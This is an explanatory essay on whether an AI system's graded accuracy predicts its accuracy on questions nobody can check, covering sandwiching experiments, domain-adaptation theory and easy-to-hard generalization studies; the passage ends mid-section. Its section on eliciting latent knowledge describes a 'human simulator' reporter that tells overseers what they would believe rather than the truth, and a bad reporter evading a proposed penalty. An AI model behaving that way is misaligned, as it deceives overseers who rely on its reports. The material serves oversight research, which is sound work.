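# Whether AI accuracy on checkable questions predicts accuracy on uncheckable ones

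## The question and why it is hard to test

People judge an AI system's accuracy by grading the answers they can check. They then rely on it for other answers, including some that nobody can check. Whether accuracy on checkable questions predicts accuracy on uncheckable ones is an open problem in machine learning and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

An overseer is the person or body that must decide how far to rely on an AI system's answers. Suppose an overseer has graded 1,000 of a system's answers, found 980 correct, and has 200 more that nobody can grade. What can the overseer conclude about those 200 from the system's 98% accuracy on the graded answers?

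If she had drawn the 200 questions at random from the same pile as the 1,000, she could expect about 196 right answers. But the 200 are the ones she couldn't grade, and whatever made them hard to grade may also have made them hard to answer. The 1,000 graded answers are the system's track record on checkable questions, whose answers she can grade reliably, at acceptable cost and in time. The other 200 questions are uncheckable because she cannot grade the answers when it matters, though the questions may well have right answers.

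### Why nobody can grade an answer

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Easy-to-verify tasks have something in common, as ravens do, but hard-to-verify tasks are a mixed group. At least four different obstacles can make it hard for an overseer to verify an answer, and some limit her more than others.

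Sometimes the checker lacks the ability to judge an answer. A patient without medical training cannot tell whether a model's advice about two drugs is sound, though a pharmacist can. Other answers may be too hard for anyone to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers cases where no human could follow the safety argument for a very capable AI system. Even a question whose answer no one can check can have exactly one right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by what determines the answer: the question alone, the question together with information it leaves out, or the taste of whoever is judging. It adds that even when the question alone determines the answer, computing it may be intractable.

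Experts may also lack agreed criteria. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score again. They estimate that before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Researchers occasionally disagreed because one had misread a proposal, but much of the disagreement was real and concerned how well a technique would work. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of a filtered set of 92 pairs, give or take roughly ten points. It is hard to treat the other 40% as errors, as one would on an arithmetic test, because the researchers also disagree with one another.

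Other questions can't be checked yet because their answers lie in the future. "Which party will win the election three years from now?" has clear criteria, but nobody can grade an answer until the election. This makes forecasts useful to researchers, who can wait, but much less useful to an overseer who has to act this week.

Finally, a check may exist but be too expensive or dangerous to run. Running a test on a piece of code costs fractions of a cent and takes milliseconds, according to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), while human graders are slow and expensive. *benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI systems on software jobs, puts human grading at about 5% of the cost of having a person do the task, so twenty gradings cost as much as the job itself. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder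 than automating capabilities*, illustrates the danger with a new drug. The direct test is to give it to a patient, but if it fails, the patient is already dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in the body.

A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* asks for tasks that are merely expensive to verify to be separated from the others, arguing that AI will probably take them over much sooner. The distinction also matters to an overseer. If her 200 answers are only expensive to check, she can pay to have a random twenty graded and learn something about the rest. She can't do this with forecasts of next decade's elections, because there are no results yet to grade them against.

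### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

Researchers often distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks instead. A crisp task, such as proving a given theorem or writing code that runs a given experiment, has clear criteria of success, so competent people agree about whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a research paper implies for its field, lacks such criteria.

A fuzzy question can still be checkable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of asking whether a photograph contains a bus. Hardly anyone could write down the rule that separates buses from everything else, but nearly everyone can judge the answer at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same class, because people recognise a good paragraph reliably enough to train a model on their judgements. They worry about the narrower set of fuzzy tasks on which human judgement errs systematically.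 The election forecast, by contrast, is a precise question that cannot be checked yet.

A fuzzy task can also become checkable over time through its effects. One example, from Griffin, is writing a good document on company culture. Nobody can grade the document directly with much confidence, but if it works, it should eventually raise profits, which can be measured.

The distinction affects what gets into a track record. Much of what we know about the accuracy of AI models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models and grade in the same way, usually against an answer key. Tasks that are hard to grade tend to be left out, so, as *benchmarking real work* argues, benchmark scores probably overstate how well models do at long real-world jobs. The missing tasks are under-represented almost by definition, but it is a further claim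 that models do worse on them. As evidence, the post offers some reports that models do worse on hand-graded tasks, and it labels these reports "anecdata".

Research also varies in how hard it is to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) places what he calls "number-go-up" research at the easy end, where the main question is whether some quantitative metric improved. Research on making models more capable includes a lot of this work. "Normal science" is harder to evaluate, and he suspects that at least some alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, is harder to evaluate than other sciences.

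### Prediction and training

Studies often merge two questions about whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. An overseer with a finished system wants to know whether its measured accuracy predicts its accuracy on uncheckable questions, while a developer wants to know whether training a model on checkable questions will improve its answers to uncheckable ones.

Developers start with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An answer key or an automatic test can supply the score. Where neither exists, developers can use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers and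 uses what it learned to score new ones. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* explains that automatic checks cost little, which lets developers run millions of attempts. Human grading is too slow for that. Checkable questions are therefore the easiest to train a model on, as well as the easiest to grade it on.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose training on checkable questions raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 98% on those questions and from 50% to 60% on uncheckable ones. (Only an all-knowing grader could measure the second pair of figures.) The developer is right to be pleased, because the training also helped on uncheckable questions. But the overseer is worse informed than before, because the gap between the accuracy she can measure and the model's accuracy on uncheckable questions has grown from 30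 points to 38.

Across twenty models of different sizes, accuracy on checkable and uncheckable questions might rise together, because larger models do most things better. An overseer could then use scores on the checkable questions to choose between the models. But training any one of them on arithmetic for another month might not improve its forecasts.

### Not knowing and not saying

A wrong answer can also mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but produces something else.

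In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic turn this into a test. They count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention gets it to do the task well, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data or putting a few worked examples before the question. A capable model that still does badly when simply asked is, in their terms, misaligned. Their example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media writing. A model that gives poor advice may therefore still have the knowledge to give good advice.

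Honesty is a related idea. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an honest model as one whose text is truthful to the best of its knowledge, so an honest model can still be wrong. Saying that a model "knows" or "believes" something is shorthand here. It means, in part, that the model passes the modest-intervention test of capability, giving good answers after a small change to its training or prompt.

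That test needs somebody who can recognise a good answer, so the overseer cannot use it on the 200 answers she is unable to judge. Her 1,000 graded answers do not solve this problem. Suppose one model gives the true answer wherever it can, and another gives whatever answer its grader will accept. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, the two models can earn exactly the same marks, so either could have scored the 98%. They would differ only where the grader errs or cannot judge, which includes the 200.

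### Stand-in overseers

To measure whether accuracy carries over to uncheckable questions, researchers would have to grade answers to those questions, but any question whose answers they can grade is checkable. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in training. Suppose developers want a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest, and they train it on something easier to grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. To measure directly whether the skill transfers, they would have to tell good experimental designs from bad ones. If they could do that reliably, they would have had less need to train on the easier task.

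Experimenters get around the obstacle by using a deliberately limited judge as a stand-in for the human overseer. The judge may be a layperson, a weaker AI model, or a set of correct answers to only the easy questions. Questions the judge can't check stand in for uncheckable ones, but the experimenters can still grade the answers.

Bowman and colleagues describe the version with human experts and non-experts, which builds on a 2021 proposal. It is called sandwiching because the researchers choose a task at which a model's ability falls between a typical person's and a specialist's. The non-experts then try to get reliable performance out of the model. They may train it, cross-examine it or compare several of its answers, but they may not use any help from the experts, including written material. When the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts grade the result. If it falls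 short, the researchers revise the method and start again. They hope to find a method reliable enough that non-experts could use it correctly on the first attempt, without an expert to check the result.

In their own modest trial, participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams for students and professionals, or from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. When they could consult a chatbot, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. The trial measured what people and a model achieve together rather than transfer. The same setup would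 measure transfer if the non-experts trained or graded the model on what they understand and the experts graded the rest.

Each group in the trial had five members, and the researchers discarded the results of one member from each. The discarded participant in the exam group had scored 84% without help, against 57% for the others. In the story group, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both discarded participants had also outperformed the model. Leaving them out was reasonable, because someone who can answer unaided is a poor stand-in for someone who cannot. But it also meant that the researchers' choice of whom to count as a judge partly determined whether the questions were "beyond the judge's ability".

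Most obviously, the substitution doesn't test questions that nobody has answered. In a sandwiching experiment, the experts know the subject, and models learn from what experts write. A model that does well on questions the layperson can't answer may be drawing on text by people very like the experts who will grade it. No such text exists for a question that no human has answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a second kind of stand-in that partly avoids this problem, using research projects that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The results are available to check the model's answers against, but the model cannot have read them.

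A failure in a stand-in experiment is therefore easier to interpret than a success. If a model's accuracy falls sharply on questions that an expert can check but a layperson cannot, an overseer has little reason to expect it to do better on questions that no expert can check, unless the failure comes from a weakness that later models will not have. If the accuracy holds up, the overseer still does not know how much of it came from experts' writings.

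Sandwiching also needs experts who agree, so it suits questions beyond the checker's ability far better than questions without agreed criteria. To reach an estimated 77% agreement in its filtered set, *TASTE* kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and only verdicts that researchers had given with strong confidence. This excluded close calls, such as the choice an overseer faces between two promising proposals.

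The experts can also all be wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and Bowkis and colleagues cite this as a case of expert judgement failing across a whole field. If those physicists had graded a sandwiching experiment in 1880, they would have marked denial of the aether as an error, and a model that shared their mistake would have passed. The Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually corrected the mistake. A stand-in experiment can expose the blind spots of its limited judge, but not those the judge shares with the experts.

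## What statistics and theory allow from a track record

### When the graded answers are a random sample

Suppose the overseer has 1,200 answers but can grade only 1,000 of them. She shuffles them, grades the first 1,000 and finds 980 correct. Chance alone determined which answers she graded, so the track record supports a precise forecast for the remaining 200.

The forecast relies on exchangeability. A set of questions is exchangeable if changing their order would not change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers. Swapping a graded question for an ungraded one would then not change what the overseer expects before she sees the grades. She has to assume exchangeability unless the questions were shuffled, which guarantees it.

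Given exchangeability, 980 right answers out of 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 96.9% to 98.8% for the model's accuracy on questions of this kind. A model with accuracy at the lower end would score 980 or better only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would score 980 or worse only 2.5% of the time. Luck also affects the remaining 200 answers, so she should expect about 191 to 199 of them to be right.

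A model that makes no errors in 300 graded answers may still have an error rate above zero. If it errs with probability p on each answer, it gets all 300 right with probability (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After n answers without an error, the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n. An overseer who could tolerate only one error in 10,000 would need about 30,000 graded answers without a mistake.

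A common formula for confidence intervals is unreliable for small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. If a model gets 20 out of 20 answers right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 answers can't show that the model is always right. The method behind the interval for 980 out of 1,000 gives 83% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, argues against the formula for samples smaller than a few hundred and recommends Wilson score or Bayesian intervals instead.

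### When the ungraded questions are a different mix

The ungraded questions are rarely a random sample. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 graded questions are easy and 100 are hard, while 180 of the 200 ungraded questions are hard.

| Kind of question | Graded | Right | Accuracy | Share of graded questions | Share of ungraded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 891 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Hard | 100 | 89 | 89% | 10% | 90% |

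The model's overall score on the graded questions is still 98%. But if it does as well on each kind of ungraded question as it did on graded questions of the same kind, it will get about 20 easy questions and 160 hard ones right, or 180 out of 200. The forecast drops to 90%, and the expected error rate rises fivefold, to 10%.

The forecast is also less certain, because most of the overseer's grading went into easy questions, which now have little effect on it. The accuracy on hard questions is estimated from only 100 graded answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 81% to 94%. That puts the forecast for the ungraded questions between about 83% and 95%.

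This calculation is an example of reweighting. Each graded answer gets a weight equal to its question type's share of the ungraded set divided by that type's share of the graded set. Hard questions make up 90% of the ungraded set and 10% of the graded set, so each hard answer gets a weight of 9 and each easy answer a weight of 1/9. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 reweighted answers carry about as much information as 123 answers from a random sample with the ungraded set's mix of questions.

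Reweighting works under covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but the relation between questions and right answers stays the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives the general weight for a question x as p_t(x)/p_s(x), where p_t(x) is how often x occurs in the target (the ungraded set) and p_s(x) is how often it occurs in the source (the graded set). The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of question in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise p_s(x) is zero for some target questions and their weight is undefined.

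Suppose half of the 200 ungraded questions are of a kind the overseer has never graded, and the 90% forecast applies only to the other half. She can expect 90 right answers from the familiar 100, and the unfamiliar 100 could add anywhere from 0 to 100 more. Overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 95%, before allowing for sampling error. Grading another 10,000 questions of the familiar kinds would not narrow that range.

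Whether the two sets overlap depends on how finely she describes the questions. If x is a question's full wording, and the wording settles the right answer, then covariate shift holds almost automatically. But few ungraded questions will match a graded one word for word, so the sets hardly overlap. If x is just "easy" or "hard", the sets overlap a lot, but she must assume that the model does as well on hard questions she can't grade as on hard questions she can, which is close to what she was trying to find out.

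Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so covariate shift is compatible with any pattern of answers. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), a lack of overlap is typical of many modern machine learning problems, whose inputs can vary in a great many ways.

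The overseer has to make assumptions, whatever formula she uses. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy works for every model and every kind of shift. Even if she knew everything about the graded questions, their answers and the ungraded questions, she couldn't determine a model's accuracy on the ungraded ones without assumptions that determine how the missing answers relate to the questions.

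Their example uses bell curves, but the same thing can happen in a clinic. Suppose a model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever. Of 1,000 patients with test results, 500 have both flu and a fever, 100 have a fever without flu, and 400 have neither. The model is right about 900 of them, or 90%. The next 1,000 patients have no test results, and 800 of them have a fever, compared with 600 in the first group.

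The receptionist may have started sending home some people without a fever. A patient with a fever is then as likely to have flu as before, and the model gets about 867 of the new patients right, which is a case of covariate shift. Alternatively, there may be a flu outbreak. If fever is as common as before both among people with flu and among people without it, then 750 of the new patients have flu and the model gets 950 right. Researchers call this label shift, because the mix of right answers has changed but the cases with each answer look the same as before.

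The clinic's records of who has a fever would be the same in both cases, but the model's accuracy would fall from 90% to 87% in one and rise to 95% in the other. To choose between the two calculations, the overseer would have to find out why more patients have fevers, perhaps by asking the receptionist.

### A bound with a missing term

An overseer might settle for an upper limit on the error rate instead of an estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive one for yes-or-no questions. Their theorem applies to a class of models, such as all the models that a given training method could produce. With high probability, every model in the class satisfies this inequality:

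error on ungraded questions ≤ error on graded questions + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The error on graded questions comes from the track record. For the overseer's model, it is about 2%.

The divergence measures how much the two sets of questions differ for models in the class. Any two of these models disagree with each other at some rate on each set, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between the two rates for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 5% of the graded questions and 25% of the ungraded ones, and no pair has a larger gap, the divergence is 0.4, which adds 20 percentage points to the bound. The overseer can estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers, because it depends only on whether models agree with each other.

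The sampling term allows for error in estimating the divergence from a limited number of questions. It equals 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of questions from each set, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which the class's models can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

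Even if d is only 1, this term comes to 1.12 with 200 questions from each set and a 5% chance of failure. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the overseer learns nothing from the bound. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 190,000 questions from each set, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 1. For a modern AI system, the inequality is therefore more useful as a list of what could go wrong than as a way to calculate a limit on its error.

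The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the graded and ungraded questions that any single model in the class can achieve. It is small if some model in the class would do well on both sets, and large otherwise. The overseer cannot calculate λ because the answers needed to measure error on the ungraded questions are missing.

She may still have good reason to think λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter from one group of users to a new user. The new user gets different email, but people mostly agree about what counts as spam, so one filter could plausibly work for everyone. However, this argument for a small λ relies on knowledge of spam and people, and the filter's score on the first group's email does not establish that λ is small.

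The impossibility paper shows why the bound cannot simply drop λ. One of its examples amounts to a long list of questions where the right answer is "no" for every odd-numbered question and "yes" for every even-numbered one. The overseer can grade only the odd-numbered questions. A model that always answers "no" scores 100% on those and 0% on the rest.

Covariate shift holds in this example, because the rule connecting questions to answers is the same throughout. The divergence is also tiny if each model in the class answers "yes" up to some point in the pile and "no" after it. Such models can't separate odd numbers from even ones, so any two of them disagree about equally often on both sets. Only λ, which is close to 1, reflects the problem. The example is contrived, but it proves that a model can have a perfect record on one set of questions and fail completely on another, even when no model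 in its class can separate the two sets.

Developers face similar limits when they train models for questions they can't grade. They can train a model to represent graded and ungraded questions similarly while keeping its error on the graded ones low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model meets both conditions and still fails on the ungraded questions. Developers can also reweight the training examples to match the ungraded questions. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that this can greatly improve a model on one task and badly damage it on another, even when nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks.

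### Two reporters with the same marks

None of this mathematics depends on why a model gives its answers. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how a truthful model and one that merely satisfies its grader can get the same scores.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. To do this well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including things the camera misses. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, the camera still shows a diamond, but the predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the theft. The developers train another part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

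Christiano and colleagues can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, so they use simple scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in complicated scenarios that people can't follow. They think this is plausible at first sight. The predictor already contains the relevant information, so translating it into words may be the most natural way to answer. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator.

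Another possible reporter, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, then gives that answer. People reach the right conclusion in every training scenario, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same marks. But if someone steals the diamond in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

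A longer track record would not tell the overseer which reporter she has. Suppose she starts out thinking the two are equally likely and then sees 1,000 correct answers. Both reporters would have given all 1,000, so she should still think them equally likely. Comparing the reporters' answers on questions she can't grade might mislead her, because wherever they disagree, the human simulator gives the answer she would have believed.

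Labelling errors make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenarios, a perfect human simulator repeats all 10 mistakes and scores 1,000, while a perfect direct translator scores 990. Training that rewards higher scores would then favour the simulator.

The developers could try to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. For example, a person could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching the video. The operator knows whether the diamond is gone, so a reporter that imitates the observers would score worse than one that works out what the best-informed human could conclude. The second reporter would still fail if an AI system tampered with the camera using physics that no human understands, and sandwiching experiments have the same limit.

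This argument shows only that correct grading cannot separate the two reporters. Training may still favour one over the other, even though both fit the same examples. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault, while a direct translator may need only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If training favours simpler models, it may favour the translator.

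Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more complex, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so simulating a person could eventually be simpler than translating. They also consider penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, because the human simulator has to work out a person's conclusions, whereas the translator can reuse the predictor's work. They describe a case in which this penalty would also fail, but they find it more promising and leave open whether the right training data could make it work.

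Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations that a person would find consistent with the video.

Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Researchers have begun to study that question empirically by testing whether real models report what they know. The answer matters less if a model knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't, because a direct translator would then be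 little better than a human simulator.

### Judging an expert without being one

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice might consider the experts' arguments, credentials and biases, or how many other experts agree with each. Goldman suggests that their track records may be the best evidence.

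Goldman argues that novices can sometimes judge whether experts' past answers were right without having the experts' knowledge, because a claim can be uncheckable at one time and checkable at another. He gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see whether it does. Similarly, a person who has no idea how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair.

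If someone is repeatedly right about such claims before other people can check them, a novice can infer that they have some special information or method, even without knowing what it is. Luck is a poor explanation, especially when there are many possible answers. Someone who guesses has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting ten yes-or-no questions right in a row. If only one of 10,000 medicines would cure a patient, they would have a one-in-10,000 chance of picking it by guessing.

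Predictions that people can check later also help with the problem of the two reporters. Suppose the overseer wrongly believes there will be no eclipse. A model that tells her what she believes now will give the wrong answer, and she will find out on the day. But a model that predicts what she will believe after the event will get the eclipse right. It may be wrong only on questions that no later event settles, or where later evidence misleads her.

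Goldman's inference also depends on his definition of an expert as someone who has extensive knowledge of a subject and can apply it successfully to new questions in that subject. An astronomer's past eclipse predictions are good evidence about her next one, because the same knowledge and methods produce both. They are much weaker evidence about her opinions on economics.

*The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, half-jokingly suggests finding economists who supported a once-unpopular but probably correct theory about the early settlement of the Americas, then following their investment advice. This might work if some general reasoning ability helps people find the truth in both subjects. An overseer who uses a model's score on mathematics problems to judge its policy advice makes a similar assumption. Goldman's argument doesn't support that assumption,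 because it concerns track records within a single subject.

Goldman describes his conclusion as "decidedly mixed". Novices can check experts' track records in principle, but they seldom know them. For example, a juror hearing two expert witnesses can't leave the courtroom to investigate how often each has been right. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train, since the trainees probably learned similar methods. He adds that some experts teach better than others.

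Unlike the juror, an overseer of an AI system can ask it thousands of questions, record its answers with their dates, and grade them as results come in, as researchers have done with some forecasts and open problems. But this record will include only questions that events eventually settle. If events never settle the kind of question she cares about, grading more forecasts won't give her the overlap that reweighting requires.

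## Experiments across levels of difficulty

Hard questions are the simplest stand-in for uncheckable ones. Researchers can train a model only on easy questions and then measure its accuracy on hard ones, to test what they call easy-to-hard generalization. The training answers are correct, unlike those in weak-to-strong experiments, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's often mistaken answers.

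### Easy examples for hard questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result using four sets of questions with answer keys. The sets were ARC (American school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts), and a selection of high-school and college mathematics and science questions from MMLU.

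People can mean different things by "hard", so Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were based on human judgment or the text itself: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the right answer.

The researchers tested open models, which anyone can download, with up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In most experiments, "training" only meant putting eight or ten questions and their answers before the test question. In others, they used 160 questions to adjust the model or a small classifier on top of it.

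They compared easy and hard training using the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (accuracy after easy training − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy after hard training − untrained accuracy)

All three accuracies are on hard questions. An SGR of 0% means easy training didn't help, and 100% means it helped as much as hard training did.

The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On college questions, for example, high-school examples helped Meta's Llama-2-70b 97% as much as college examples did.

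Some of these estimates are very uncertain. There were only 603 college questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 97% figure runs from 38% to 156%. An SGR above 100% means that easy training worked better than hard training. For StrategyQA, the estimate is 72%, with an interval from −21% to 165%. The estimate for school science is much more certain, with an interval by grade level of 86% to 106%.

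The benefit also shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On the college questions, eighth-grade science examples gave an SGR of 74%, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

Third-grade science examples help with college questions, even though ten examples can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge that the model already has from its original training, whatever the difficulty of the question. This would explain why the level of the examples matters so little. It would also mean that the result depends on the model having learned the relevant material, much of it presumably from text by people who knew the answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

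### What the SGR leaves out

Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones. The SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80%. After training on easy questions, the model might also get 85% of easy questions right. An overseer who graded only the easy answers and expected the same accuracy on hard questions would overestimate it by 27 percentage points. She couldn't detect this error from the SGR, because the formula doesn't include accuracy on easy questions.

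The results were similar for arithmetic problems. Llama-2-70b had an SGR of 79% on hard ones, which took six or more steps to solve. With eight examples, it solved 56% of a general mix of problems but fewer than 30% of the hard ones, whether the examples were easy, medium or hard. Accuracy also fell on harder questions in the other three sets, under almost every measure of difficulty.

The SGR is therefore useful to a developer deciding which training data to buy. If hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones and help only slightly more, easy ones may be the better purchase. But the overseer needs to know how far accuracy falls between the questions she graded and the ones she couldn't, and it can fall a long way even when the SGR is high.

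### Judging solutions and writing them

Models may carry over some skills from easy problems to hard ones better than others. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared writing solutions with judging them. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Using only solutions to easy problems, they trained some models to write solutions and others, the evaluators, to score them. The best evaluators learned to judge both the individual steps and the final answer.

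To test an evaluator, Sun and colleagues had another model write many solutions to each problem and then held a vote among the final answers. They compared a majority vote, in which every solution counts equally, with a weighted vote, in which solutions the evaluator scored higher count for more. The weighted vote did better, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. They concluded that evaluators carry over to hard problems better than models that write solutions.

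A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores gave the right answer to 52.5% of the problems. Plain majority votes among 256 solutions from models of the same size reached at most 46.4%, even when the models had trained on problems of every level. Part of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions in the weighted vote.

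They found a similar effect in programming. They trained an evaluator on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. On interview-level problems, the share of fully correct programs rose from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%. On competition problems, it rose from 0% to 3%, which is three problems out of 100.

These evaluators were useful because they could pick out better solutions from many candidates, which doesn't require them to be right most of the time. An overseer with one answer to an uncheckable question would need to know how often the evaluator is right when it approves an answer, and better voting results don't show that.

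Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their best 7-billion-parameter model improved much more on easy problems than on hard ones:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 29.2 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 37.8 points |

The test included roughly 260 hard problems, so the gain on those was about three more correct answers. An overseer who graded only the easy problems would see the model improve by almost ten points and might reasonably expect more progress on the hard ones than there was.

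The SGR can be misleading when training on hard problems lowers accuracy, as it did for one model in the same experiments. The model solved 12.2% of the hard problems before reinforcement learning. Training it on easy problems, with rewards for correct final answers, raised this to 14.1%. Training it on hard problems instead lowered it to 9.2%, perhaps because a model that solves so few hard problems seldom receives a reward. The resulting SGR is about −63%, even though training on easy problems improved accuracy. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a similar measure because models trained on easy problems sometimes outperformed models trained on problems from every level.

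### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They suspected that earlier studies had relied too heavily on human ideas of difficulty and had divided questions into too few levels. To rank questions by how hard they are for models, they collected existing results from a public leaderboard. The results covered six question sets, with right and wrong answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each.

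They turned these results into difficulty scores using item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare exam questions and students. In its one-parameter version, each model j has an ability θ_j and each question i has a difficulty β_i. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%, and if it is lower by 2, the chance is about 12%. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed answers. A question gets a high difficulty score if even strong models tend to miss it.

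The formula simplifies by placing all models on one scale of ability, though one model may be good at algebra and another at history. But Kordi and colleagues got almost the same ranking of questions when they used only a random quarter of the models. Two newer models that were not used to make the ranking also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

They then sorted each question set by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. For each test bin, they compared the fine-tuned model's accuracy with its accuracy before fine-tuning.

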